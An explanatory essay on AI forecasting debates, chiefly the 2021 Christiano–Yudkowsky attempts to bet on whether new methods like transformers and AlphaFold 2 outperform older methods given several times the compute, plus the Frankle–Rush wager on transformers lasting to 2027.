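# Betting on AI progress: new methods against older methods given more compute

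## What is being compared, and why forecasters argue about it

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from new methods and partly from running known methods with more computation, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a bet that would expose the disagreement. One kind of bet they discussed compares a new system with earlier methods given several times as much computation.

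AlphaFold 2 is one of the cases the forecasters discussed. Fortune (2020) reported that this program, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could predict a protein's shape to within the width of an atom from the genetic sequence that encodes it. DeepMind showed this result at a competition in November 2020, where it had entered an earlier AlphaFold two years before. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged that the first program was in line with the usual expectations of academic progress, though at a quicker pace, and that the second was a far larger advance. Forecasters can ask whether the methods that came before AlphaFold 2 would have matched it if given ten times the compute. If so, a rival with a larger budget could have had the same result without DeepMind's ideas. If not, those ideas improved the predictions more than a tenfold increase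 in compute would have.

### The terms of the comparison

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. In inference, it runs the finished model on a new case. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral roughly estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took 50,000 hours on A100 chips and cost about $80,000. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the total is at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP. On this estimate, ten times as much compute would have cost less than a million dollars, which plenty of institutions could have paid. It is still an open question whether the older methods could have made use of that much compute.

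The bets mostly concern training compute, but extra inference compute can also improve results, and a forecaster who overlooks this will credit the improvement to the new method. For example, in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that the first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo was four to five stones (a unit of playing strength) stronger than the best Go programs of four years earlier. He attributed about one of those stones to the greater amount of compute AlphaGo used while playing.

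The baseline is the older method that a new method is compared against. The state of the art is the best published result on a task at a given date. If the inventors of a new method pick a baseline that was already behind the state of the art, their method looks better than it is.

Loss is a model's average prediction error, so lower is better; for a language model it reflects how little probability the model assigned to the word that in fact came next. Loss tends to fall in a regular way as compute rises. Researchers fit a curve to this regularity, which they call a scaling law, and a common form is

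L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

where C is compute, A and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs, and E is a floor below which the method's loss does not go at any budget. Take b = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A new method "worth ten times the compute" delivers the same 11 per cent reduction with no extra spending. If the new method's loss lies below the older method's floor, however, no multiple of compute closes the gap, and the answer to the AlphaFold question is no, whether one offers ten times the compute or ten thousand.

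In another of their 2021 exchanges, Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on why one should convert results into compute instead of simply comparing scores. Yudkowsky complained that a percentage fall in loss conveys almost nothing about how far OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. He wanted statements of the form "the previous state of the art would have needed five times the computation" to reach the same level, or so many times the training samples. Christiano accepted training samples as the natural unit for the case they were discussing, a program that had learned Atari games from little data.

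Much of the evidence concerns two designs for language models, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent neural network that processes text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It was the leading language architecture before 2017, but its training is hard to spread over many processors because each step depends on the one before it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the GPT models are transformers. A transformer relates all positions in a text to one another through attention, which computes a weighted mixture of the other positions for each position. Its training runs in parallel across the whole text.

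### Compute, algorithms and data

AI progress comes from data as well as algorithms and compute, and protein folding shows why data should be considered separately. In 1971, laboratories in Britain and the United States set up the Protein Data Bank, a public store of experimentally determined structures. Communications of the ACM calls its contents crucial to the growing success of AI models of proteins. By couteiral's count, it held about 140,000 structures in 2018 and has since grown to roughly 240,000, many of them near-duplicates. A 2020 method trained on that year's edition has more examples to learn from than its predecessor had, an advantage that comes from neither better ideas nor more compute. A clean test of ideas against compute would train both methods on the same data.

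Compute and algorithms are hard to separate. In a later 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano observed that a method developed at one scale generally stops working well at a much larger scale unless it is adjusted. OpenAI made small changes to normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, even between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which people often cite as a pure case of scaling up. So "the old method with ten times the compute" could mean either the old program unchanged or the old program after competent engineers have spent some months making it run at the new size. The second is the fairer baseline but is harder to define, because enough adjustment turns an old method into a new one.

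### Two older arguments

The dispute follows a well-known 2008 debate about the future of AI between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment counts as the transition. He also thought the first human-like AI systems would be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had begun to build human-like AI, added compute and the AI's own abilities would make it vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years. Christianoıs 2018 essay took up the case for gradual change with new arguments.

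The other text people cite is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton looked back over computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and found the same sequence in each. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, and then a more general method that could use growing amounts of computation overtook those programs. He named search and learning as the two families of method that can use computation in this way.

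Sutton's claim is about which ideas last, so he does not fit neatly with those who credit compute. On his account, the winning programs were often new methods, and they won because they kept improving as computers got cheaper. The transformer fits that description well, so both sides can cite it. Those who credit compute can attribute its results to compute, while those who credit new methods can argue that nobody could have achieved the same results by running the older architecture on more machines. Sutton's history does not establish how much compute the losing methods would have needed.

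### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expect

Christiano is surprised by giant jumps on problems where many people are making slow, steady progress, and he does not expect most of the total progress to come from such jumps. He also expects that many people will generally be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He told Yudkowsky that these claims describe what is typical, and he applies them to the most powerful future systems because the money at stake there will be enormous. He therefore expects advances in a crowded, well-funded field to come from larger scale and a long series of small improvements. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, put this in statistical terms, arguing that with thousands or millions of contributors, ideas are spread widely enough for the law of large numbers to hold as a first approximation.

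Christiano accepts that the first version of a technology can appear suddenly. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who took part in the conversations, explained his position using the Wright brothers. Their aeroplane caused a sudden jump in the height flown, but almost nobody had been trying to improve that. Many people were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, and the aeroplane made no immediate difference to it. Christiano thinks the kind of AI that will matter most has already had its equivalent of the first flight, and that the remaining stage is the growth of an industry around it.

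Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same aeroplane. Earlier machines did not fly and this one did, and he thinks people who had studied trends in transport beforehand would have struggled to predict it. He expects that a technique left unchanged will often stop improving, and that occasionally an algorithm as important as the transformer will raise the overall trend. He thinks the floor in the scaling law for existing methods matters a great deal. In 2021 he guessed that human-level AI would need at least one more large insight and perhaps two to four, and that a system built like GPT would need far more than ten times the compute to get the same results, if it could get them at all.

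Part of Yudkowsky's case comes from evolution. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second produced mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a very long time, whereas companies will be looking for every change that makes their products more useful. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument where companies are in fact looking, but it applies less well to neglected research, where Yudkowsky thinks the decisive step may well occur.

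Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more about engineering than their slogans suggest. Both accept that nobody can add layers to a network without changing anything else, and Yudkowsky grants that a big change in design brings a minor improvement more often than a major one. But they could not agree on what counts as a big idea. Yudkowsky considered it a big insight to discover how to train deep networks without the signals inside them exploding or dying away. Christiano saw the same history as an accumulation of smaller insights (residual connections, better activation functions, batch normalisation, careful starting values) that different people had mostly developed in different places. When Christiano listed some possible changes to the transformer and Yudkowsky sorted them into large and small, Christiano remarked that by this standard large changes were already arriving more than once a year.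 Counting big ideas would therefore not distinguish their views, but measuring the gain from each one might. One way to express that gain is the amount of compute an older method would need to catch up.

### What it means for forecasts

Some forecasts of powerful AI depend directly on how much progress comes from new methods rather than more compute. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said her proxy was the amount of computation needed to train a single model that would transform the world if many copies of it were at work everywhere. A forecaster who follows this approach extrapolates how fast computation gets cheaper, spending grows, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed. This works tolerably well if algorithms improve at a steady rate, but an idea that cut the requirement a hundredfold in one year would bring the date of powerful AI forward with hardly any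 warning.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about how much software progress a given increase in compute is ordinarily worth. Speaking off the cuff, Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the hardware might bring the most powerful systems three months nearer, while Christiano guessed that doubling compute was worth about a year of software progress. Ten times the compute is about 3.3 doublings, which equals about ten months of software progress at Yudkowsky's rate and more than three years at Christiano's. These figures help explain why a single idea worth a factor of ten in compute would trouble Christiano much more, since he would count it as three years of the whole field's work.

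How quickly advanced AI arrives affects what people should do beforehand. Christiano predicts that world output, which now doubles in roughly 25 years, will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. In that case, Astral Codex Ten argues, there will be time to test systems somewhat weaker than humans and to involve governments, and the result will depend on many competing actors. If AI arrived suddenly, the first developer would have to rely on safety methods that researchers had worked out in advance, without trial and error.

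A bet about compute multiples would test only one link in this chain. Shulman expects wild acceleration once AI systems improve their own hardware and software, and he doesn't think a great algorithmic leap is needed to start it; he called such a leap a "separate, additional miracle". Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Loss can also fall smoothly while the abilities that people care about appear abruptly. The GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard language-modelling measure, but the writer Gwern Branwen objected that no one could tell from that trend at which value a model would become useful. Yudkowsky took up the objection and asked what it could mean to be a gradualist about the important questions when the smooth curves have no known relation to them. Christiano replied that he would happily forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark then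 in use, and that Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought these were the wrong ones.

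## The bets Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began looking for a bet in mid-September, and an early candidate concerned economic growth. Yudkowsky was ready to argue against the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicts, but he thought such a bet could resolve in his favour only when the world ended. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky needed some way to come out ahead sooner, and asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive once a system reached the core of general intelligence. Yudkowsky responded with a historical case, asking whether the lines would jump in a way that Christiano found interesting if someone added transformers to those graphs.

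Christiano thought not, though he had only one good graph in mind and was partly guessing what a fuller search would show. He said transformers had helped significantly on the tasks of their day, but the jump was not huge compared with the gains from continuing to enlarge models or improving architectures in other ways. Transformers had also arrived before researchers began testing on the tasks where they help a lot. Yudkowsky then said that the technology he fears could start with no big jump on established tasks and instead do well on some unpopular task, improving much faster there as it grew. That possibility makes any benchmark bet risky for him.

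A week later, Christiano and colleagues argued about the game of Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses), and that AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took five, so it came eleven years early. Extra hardware and inflated ratings explained part of the lead, but his best guess was that the program was still about ten years ahead of the trend. He did not count this heavily against his own view, because so few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. In deep learning as a whole, he said, new ideas were increasingly equivalent to modest increases in model size, and big surprises were getting rarer. One can test that claim by measuring how much extra compute would produce the same improvement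 as a new idea.

### Cotra's basket of benchmarks

Cotra reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity he chose. Yudkowsky replied that a bet needs a real disagreement, so he could not look up something that superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) were very confident about and demand that Christiano bet against it. Cotra then suggested taking N performance measures, each with a known trend relating performance to model size, and betting on whether the trend would break upward in more than K of them within two or three years. They could also bet on downward breaks. If the work put him off, she thought they could find someone to choose the benchmarks.

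A basket suits this dispute better than a single test because Christiano accepts that some trends may break, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know which ones will. Yudkowsky thought their disagreement would be more visible over a portfolio, but he was nervous about how Christiano would define a "break" and what probabilities each of them would assign. With twenty benchmarks, a bet on more than two upward breaks is very different from a bet on more than ten. To choose the threshold, each man would look up how often such trends had broken in the past, and they would probably arrive at the same number.

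Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the time AI systems take to go from human parity to superhuman performance. He imagined that if the record showed this interval shrinking, Christiano would bet that the trend would continue. Yudkowsky would object that the trend fit his own view and that Christiano ought to predict a constant interval, and Christiano would reply that he could follow trends like any other good forecaster. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to agree on a bet if neither of them could look at the graphs and they knew only, say, the values for 2010 and 2011, because each would then have to rely on his theory. They would also need a field that neither of them already knew well, which is hard to find.

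Cotra tried to frame a bet that didn't depend on dates. As she understood him, Christiano would predict that a model ten times bigger, from the same family of architectures, would perform as well as the scaling curves implied. Yudkowsky thought a major innovation might bend the curves by greatly reducing the compute needed for a given performance, so he could bet that Christiano's predictions would be less accurate than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky agreed in broad principle but remained pessimistic about the terms. He also had a reason to expect benchmark trends to hold for a while even if he was right about AI. People tune their systems to the benchmark, so scores can stay on trend while becoming a worse measure of the ability that people care about. He said a human judge's sense that a program is intelligent would be harder to fool, but much harder to measure and bet on.

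Yudkowsky was more interested in questions on which Christiano would bet against superforecasters. Christiano said he would bet on machine-learning topics even if Yudkowsky simply copied their forecasts, and Shulman pointed them to a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, but this produced no bet either. Yudkowsky then suggested they work backwards from their pictures of the final years. He asked whether a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would fit his picture better than Christiano's if it came before AI had greatly accelerated growth. Christiano put the chance that such a proof would come before sustained world growth of 7 per cent a year at one in three. On reflection he did not find the event very surprising, and he thought they would learn more from jumps in performance.

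### More good than four times the compute

While listing the events that would count against him, Christiano had already said that the size of jump that surprised him was shrinking over time. In a few years, he said, he would be very surprised if a clever idea achieved even the equivalent of a factor of four. On 24 September Yudkowsky asked him to explain, and Christiano said he would be "surprised if a clever innovation does more good than spending 4x more compute".

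This sounded so easy to beat that Yudkowsky wondered whether he had misunderstood. He asked whether transformers would have beaten it in the year they came out, compared with the recurrent and convolutional networks then used on text. (A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position.) Christiano at first thought that even transformers would probably fall short, and he was certain they would if compared with convolutional networks. For recurrent networks, he proposed using the translation results in the original transformer paper. From these he read a gain of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French, both well above four.

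A reader who later reanalyzed the paper's figures doubted that they supported such a definite claim. In the conversation, Christiano accepted the figures, said they surprised him, and called the paper evidence against his view, though only one data point among a great many. Yudkowsky advised having an assistant check any published result that one finds so surprising. Christiano kept his prediction that such wins would get harder as the field grew, and he did not expect future ones on the scale of the transformer. Yudkowsky did, and he called this a very promising point of difference.

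They still had to decide what counts as one innovation. Yudkowsky described an idea whose first demonstration works only slightly better than the old method, perhaps because its inventors had little compute. Two years later, with other people's improvements added, it is four or ten times as efficient. He suspected that Christiano would see those later improvements as the important part. He also asked about a single idea followed by six months of fiddly engineering. Christiano answered that they should compare the work it took to find the innovation with all the work people had already put into the problem.

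Yudkowsky tested this definition on a case in which a hundred startups, with $10 billion of funding between them, are searching for ideas. One of them, a $100 million company, finds an idea ten times more efficient on problems worth billions. Christiano called the idea an innovation because he counted only the winner's budget, rather than treating the discovery as a fair return on the whole $10 billion. This makes the bet easier for him to lose, since he cannot explain away a large gain by pointing to everyone else who was searching. It also means a judge would need to know how many people worked on the winning system and on its rivals.

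### Tenfold gains in translation

Machine translation became the test case because the transformer paper had used it and companies cared about it. Christiano said he would be surprised to see a tenfold gain there "today", but admitted that he knew very little about the field. Yudkowsky thought it would violate Christiano's view if DeepMind matched the old state of the art with a tenth of the compute. Christiano agreed that it would count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by that much within the next year.

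How much a large gain would surprise Christiano depended on how crowded the field was, meaning how many people and how much money were already devoted to the problem. He thought the world was not taking translation all that seriously, but was taking it more seriously than in 2016, and more seriously than any other field where large jumps in performance were still happening. A large gain in translation would therefore surprise him less than the same gain on a task that could transform the economy. He guessed that a bright idea in translation already beat rival methods of its time by a factor of less than ten, and that this factor was falling. He guessed that it would drop below ten in other fields by the time they became as crowded, and that it would be below two for transformative tasks.

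The size of the winning group also matters to Christiano's view. He is not surprised when a group dominates after putting in as much effort as everyone before it combined, especially if the earlier efforts were badly coordinated. If the only competitors are hobbyists, a team needs to be only somewhat bigger than one hobbyist to dominate. He finds it hard to explain a small group getting far ahead of a large field. He accepted that this had happened with the transformer and with AlexNet, the 2012 network that greatly improved image recognition, but he thought AlexNet was the much bigger jump and expected later jumps to keep shrinking. If teams of ten or twenty people were still achieving hundredfold gains as transformative AI came near, the world would be very different from the one he describes.

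Christiano wanted the new method compared with a baseline from the same time, built by one of the ninety-nine startups that had missed the idea. Yudkowsky had said that papers claim tenfold savings all the time, though usually over the state of the art from two years earlier, which exaggerates the new method's advantage. Christiano did not find such claims plausible for problems people care about.

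Yudkowsky then made up a case to find out which questions Christiano would ask. In it, DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023 that is good enough that people can use it to read a foreign novel or text with a contractor in Indonesia and find only minor errors. Some people at DeepMind have heard about the debate, so the company publishes a graph showing that the program reached the previous best loss with one-twelfth of the training compute. However, the previous best is a year old, and the new program uses "Sideways Batch Regularization", a fictional technique that the old one lacked. Yudkowsky noted that twelve is more than ten, which leaves some margin for error.

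That margin is small, because a gain of twelve stays above ten only if the year of ordinary progress and the borrowed technique together account for a factor of no more than 1.2. Christiano roughly guessed that a year of software progress is worth about one doubling of compute. That would halve the gain to six over a contemporary baseline, before any deduction for the extra technique. Six is above Christiano's fourfold figure but below the tenfold one, so on the same graph Yudkowsky would win the fourfold bet and Christiano would win the tenfold bet.

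Christiano's questions were mostly about the market. He asked how good Google's own translation would be by then and, if the new program was expensive or better only on long texts, whether anyone had an economic reason to work on that problem. He was unsure that Google would earn anything from translating novels well, but chatting with contractors clearly passed his test. He would accept the case without a benchmark graph if other people had been trying to do well on some comparable evaluation. Yudkowsky pointed out that without a graph it would be harder to measure the factor of ten, or to know that DeepMind hadn't simply used more compute. Christiano agreed that real cases would almost certainly be harder to judge than this one, and said that a clean measurement would surprise him more.

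### Old results for less, or new results out of reach

A factor of ten can mean two different things. A compute-equivalent gain of ten means the old method would need ten times its compute to match the new method's result. A compute saving of ten means the new method reaches the old method's result with a tenth of the compute. The two factors are equal if the loss curves stay the same horizontal distance apart on a logarithmic scale of compute, but they differ when the old curve flattens.

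Suppose an old method has a loss of 3.00 on one unit of compute and 2.95 on ten units, because it has nearly reached its floor. A new method has a loss of 2.90 on one unit and 3.20 on a tenth of a unit. The new method's improvement at the same budget is a modest 0.10, but its compute-equivalent gain is more than ten, because the old method is still worse with ten times the compute. The new method does not provide a tenfold saving, however, because its loss on a tenth of a unit is well above the old method's 3.00 on one unit.

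Both men found it more impressive for a new method to match an old result with a tenth of the compute than for an old method to fall short of a new result with ten times the compute, though for somewhat different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks of techniques as saturating, after which more training doesn't help until people find new ones. If old techniques regularly stop improving, it is ordinary for one to fail to catch up with ten times the compute, and this doesn't impress him much. A new method that matches the old result with a tenth of the compute has to win at a scale where the old method was still improving. Yudkowsky guessed that the best methods from before the transformer would probably have failed or levelled off if researchers had scaled them up even to the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

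Christiano put more weight on the adjustments that any method needs when it is scaled up. An old method that is simply given ten times the compute has not had those adjustments, so it may fail for reasons that have little to do with any big idea in the new method. He expected this to matter less in future, as all experiments approached the limit of what anyone could afford, because a new method would then no longer have room to grow tenfold beyond its rivals.

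He saw that this could leave them with nothing to bet on, because they might agree on both questions. They might both think it unlikely that anyone would match old results with a tenth of the compute, but likely that someone would get new results that the old method could not reach with ten times the compute.

It is also cheaper to test whether a new method can match an old one with a tenth of the compute than to run the old one with ten times as much. Yudkowsky had been about to object that nobody would spend ten times the price of a large model to settle their bet. To test the saving, a laboratory needs only a small run of its new method and the old one's published score. Even so, Yudkowsky thought it really unlikely that developers of expensive models would release the necessary data. Christiano was prepared to estimate the multiple instead, by comparing the new system's lead over the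 competition with the rough gain in performance from a tenfold increase in model size. He warned that the answer depends heavily on how big the models already are, and on whether further scaling brings little.

### AlphaFold 2 against its predecessors

A reader of the published conversations proposed the same kind of bet late in 2021, before the exchange about fourfold and tenfold gains appeared. Yudkowsky would bet that AlphaFold 2 beats earlier algorithms even when those have ten times the compute, and Christiano would bet that the earlier algorithms win. The reader added that the two men could replace AlphaFold 2 with anything Yudkowsky thought contained some "secret sauce", whether or not its performance was on trend. When the September transcript came out, the reader asked for credit for anticipating it.

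The AlphaFold version is flawed as a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky because Christiano had already conceded most of it. When Yudkowsky asked him to name events, like the transformer, that should not happen again, and suggested AlphaFold 2, Christiano said that it counted and was probably a bigger multiplier, if anything. But he questioned how many people had really worked on the methods it beat. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had used about twenty deep-learning researchers, whereas earlier teams had included at most one to three less impressive ones. He would not have been surprised to learn that DeepMind had used a thousand times the compute, but he would have been very surprised if one of those smaller teams could have used that much and got anywhere near the same results.

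So Christiano and Yudkowsky would probably have taken the same side. Christiano thinks protein folding had few serious competitors, so his view allows for a team with more people to make a large gain. He called AlphaFold a data point against him, though not much evidence. Yudkowsky thinks such a small number of competitors is typical of the world. He expects that there are many more fields in which nobody has made a serious attempt, and that results like AlphaFold's will keep coming from them.

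Christiano suggested another bet, on how well an open-source replication of AlphaFold performed relative to the original. Yudkowsky objected that it is enormously easier to do what someone has already done. He believed the replicators had known roughly what DeepMind did, and that the few earlier researchers would not have thought of doing it that way. A replication can show how much compute a method needs once people know about it, but the compute multiple leaves out how long the field would have taken to find the method, which matters to Yudkowsky.

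### A world without transformers

After the transcript appeared, a commenter, apparently Gwern Branwen, objected to Christiano's remark that the step from LSTM to transformer was too small to count. He said that LSTMs rarely have more than about 100 million parameters, and thought this was because they scale badly and already perform poorly at that size. Extrapolating loosely from published results on speech, he estimated the transformer's advantage at about six times. He considered this a lower bound because the speech task was too easy to show the full difference. He doubted that anyone could train a recurrent network the size of GPT-3.

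Christiano replied that a graph like that would not produce a sudden takeoff, even if the old methods worked poorly at whatever scale AI researchers were then using. He said a sudden takeoff could happen if researchers were using 10³⁰ FLOP with methods that had stopped improving at 10²⁵, and the new method was worth more than a factor of ten. A new idea could then immediately use a large amount of existing compute that the old methods could not. He thought the transformer was a poor example of this, and that fields generally become smoother as they grow. A sudden takeoff could also happen if AI researchers were using only a small part of the world's compute, so that a modest improvement set off a very rapid expansion. Christiano said that anyone who expected this should bet on compute budgets in the near future.

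Branwen asked why the transformer was a poor example. He argued that recurrent networks were not "a tweak or two away" from it, and that the longer the field had gone without transformers, the more unused compute would have accumulated. In a world without them, he thought, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and failed to get useful results. Researchers would have continued using small recurrent networks and called the technology mature. He thought one could observe this world "by simply looking", because no improved recurrent network had appeared to continue the trend.

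Christiano denied that anyone can observe it that way, because what happens in a world without transformers depends on what other research people would have done and how well it would have gone. LSTMs combined with attention were already popular when the transformer arrived. Christiano asked Branwen exactly what to imagine had been different. For example, someone might have proposed attention in 2014 without anyone taking it up, or attention between an input and an output sentence might have become common without anyone thinking of applying it within a single text. Christiano might accept Branwen's conclusion under some of these assumptions, but he would find those assumptions implausible.

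Christiano seems right that the absence of large recurrent networks proves little, since researchers who had the transformer had little reason to keep improving recurrent networks. Branwen's evidence concerns only how well the recurrent networks people actually built could use more compute. Even on that question, another reader was puzzled, recalling that Branwen had once expected recurrent networks to hold up with minor changes to remove their bottlenecks. Anyone betting on ten times the compute would likewise have to specify whether they mean the old program as it was or what the field could have achieved by improving it.

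Yudkowsky wrote that Branwen's account matched his own rough sense of these architectures. Christiano agreed that transformers were a big deal but called the account a bad guess at what would have happened. The account made him want even more to bet with Yudkowsky, about either history or the future.

### Why they did not agree on terms

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one bet, about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they never agreed on one about compute multiples. Setting terms was difficult partly because Christiano expected to be surprised by a large gain from a new method in crowded fields with high stakes, and in 2021 he thought the total stakes had been low and no deep-learning laboratory was close to being profitable. Yudkowsky called it a shame that he could not yet test this view, because he thought the world might end before most laboratories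 became profitable.

Yudkowsky's expectations were no easier to turn into odds. He believed many more ideas like the transformer remained to be found, but he was less sure that anyone was paying researchers to look for them. When Christiano asked whether big wins would keep coming as fields matured, Yudkowsky answered that his view allowed for this much more than Christiano's did. A year without a tenfold gain would therefore be only weak evidence against his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprised people like Christiano, without naming a future event that Christiano would forecast badly.

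Christiano wanted probabilities, even for unlikely events. If Yudkowsky gave something "crazy" a 20 per cent chance and Christiano gave it 5, they could collect five such cases and see whether any happened. If the cases were independent, the chance that none would happen was about 33 per cent by Yudkowsky's probabilities and 77 per cent by Christiano's, so seeing none would favour Christiano by a little over two to one. Christiano also offered numbers for machine translation, measured in money instead of compute. He guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year, and that this value would come closer to doubling each year than to jumping tenfold. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed large jumps in how many people used machine translation, but was much less clear about whether anyone could charge them much for it.

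Christiano and Yudkowsky also had the same forecasting habits. Yudkowsky remarked that both knew about superforecasting and would predict the near future by extending straight lines wherever they could find them. Christiano thought it plausible that they agreed about the next few years, but if so, he did not want to hear in five years that the world had turned out as Yudkowsky said. Yudkowsky expected that if they negotiated over a basket of trends, each would consult the record first, because each believed that his theory fitted ordinary reality. Yudkowsky would then say that Christiano would have predicted fewer breaks without the data, and Christiano would say that Yudkowsky ought to be predicting many more.

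## Wagers that were signed, and what they could not tell apart

Christiano and Yudkowsky never settled terms for a compute bet, but they and others signed wagers about AI progress that depend on simpler facts. In each of the three below, the parties named a result and a date, so a judge only has to look at the systems that exist by then. Judging a compute comparison would require estimating what an older method would have achieved with more compute than anyone gave it.

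The simpler bets reveal less about causes, because a system's score depends on its method, the compute used in training and in answering, the data, and the engineering work. An outcome bet shows only whether these together were enough.

### Will the transformer still lead in 2027?

Jonathan Frankle, then a computer scientist at Harvard, has bet Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still "hold the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. The proposition is reproduced in *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold about their wager. It doesn't mention compute, price or model size, and it doesn't list the benchmarks.

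In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) asked Rush why he had taken the "No" side. Rush said he had become interested in S4, a state-space model, which reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size summary. S4 was doing well on various tasks, and he thought it was arguably closer in spirit to a recurrent network than to a transformer. While preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, he had also concluded that their core design had hardly changed. The innovations had been in datasets, pre-training and various extensions, and code from 2017 still looked much like current code. He wondered whether that would be true after another five years.

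Even in 2022 Rush guessed he would lose. Training a very large model requires collecting compute and building systems years ahead, so he expected developers to avoid major design changes even if a better architecture existed. He described a loop in which manufacturers build the transformer into their hardware, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. Potts suggested that if training became cheap, someone could quickly try the next idea and Rush might win after all. Rush agreed, and called the wager "as much a bet about the progress of science and the sociology of science" as about language processing. He added that this differed slightly from asking which model is best at a hundred million parameters.

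That difference can decide the wager. Suppose a new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of ten, but cautious laboratories train it with only a twentieth of the compute they give their best transformer. It then performs like a transformer with half the leader's compute, and Frankle wins despite the tenfold gain. Now suppose the new architecture has a gain of only 1.3 and every laboratory adopts it at full scale. It could take first place on most benchmarks, and Rush would win even though the gain is well below the factor of four that Christiano said would surprise him.

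Frankle's reasons for his bet don't show that he believes in steady scaling either. According to TubeGraph, which publishes machine-made summaries of videos, he said in an interview that science tends to advance in big leaps followed by periods of consolidation. He considered it "ahistorical" to expect something to far outperform the transformer so soon, and he remained confident about the bet. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's belief in occasional large ideas could therefore bet on the transformer because the last large idea was recent.

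One trader on Manifold gave up a "No" position for another reason, having come to believe that researchers would mostly stop searching for architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead. The trader cited GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If so, there would be plenty of new methods, but all of them would be applied to transformers, and Frankle would win the wager.

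### What counts as transformer-like

The hardest term to apply is "Transformer-like", because designers now mix attention with other ways of passing information along a text. They do so to reduce computation, which in standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Each position t has a query vector q, and every position i has a key k and a value v. The output at t is a sum of the values, weighted in proportion to exp(q_t · k_i), so each query has to be compared with every key. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach gives the example of four positions, which need 16 computations, and eight, which need 64. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to reduce this computation, including more efficient forms of attention, recurrent networks, state-space models and hybrids, to judge whether the pure-attention transformer might soon face a serious challenge.

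Linear attention is one of the cheaper forms. In its simplest version the designer drops the exponential and weights each value by the plain product q_t · k_i. The sum can then be rearranged so that the computer keeps a single running table S:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, and output_t = S_t q_t

The table stays the same size however long the text is, and each new word requires one update, so the total work grows only in proportion to length. But this is also how a recurrent network operates. A state-space layer has a very similar form,

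h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t, and output_t = C h_t

where x is the input, h is the stored state, and A, B and C control what the layer keeps, adds and reads out. If A leaves the old state unchanged, B x_t adds the product of value and key, and C applies the query, this is linear attention again. One engineer can therefore call a layer a variant of attention and another can call it a recurrent layer, and both can point to the same equations.

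Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer in varying proportions. Dubach cites Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba with three linear layers for each full-attention layer, and Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21, with seven state-space layers for each attention layer. Other prediction markets have needed a cutoff for such models. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between positions, and it includes linear attention. Qwen3-Next therefore qualifies, but it would fail if only full attention counted, because only a quarter of its layers use it. Jamba has attention in an eighth of its layers, so it fails unless state-space layers also count as a kind of attention.

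Other markets defined a transformer differently. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires multi-head self-attention (several attention computations side by side) at the core of the model and permits a list of modifications. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* instead depended on whether the leading architecture was at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks, and a result too close to call would count for the transformer. Most hybrids would probably pass as transformers under this test, since they keep much of the transformer design, but the test relies on the market creator's sense of how different two architectures are.

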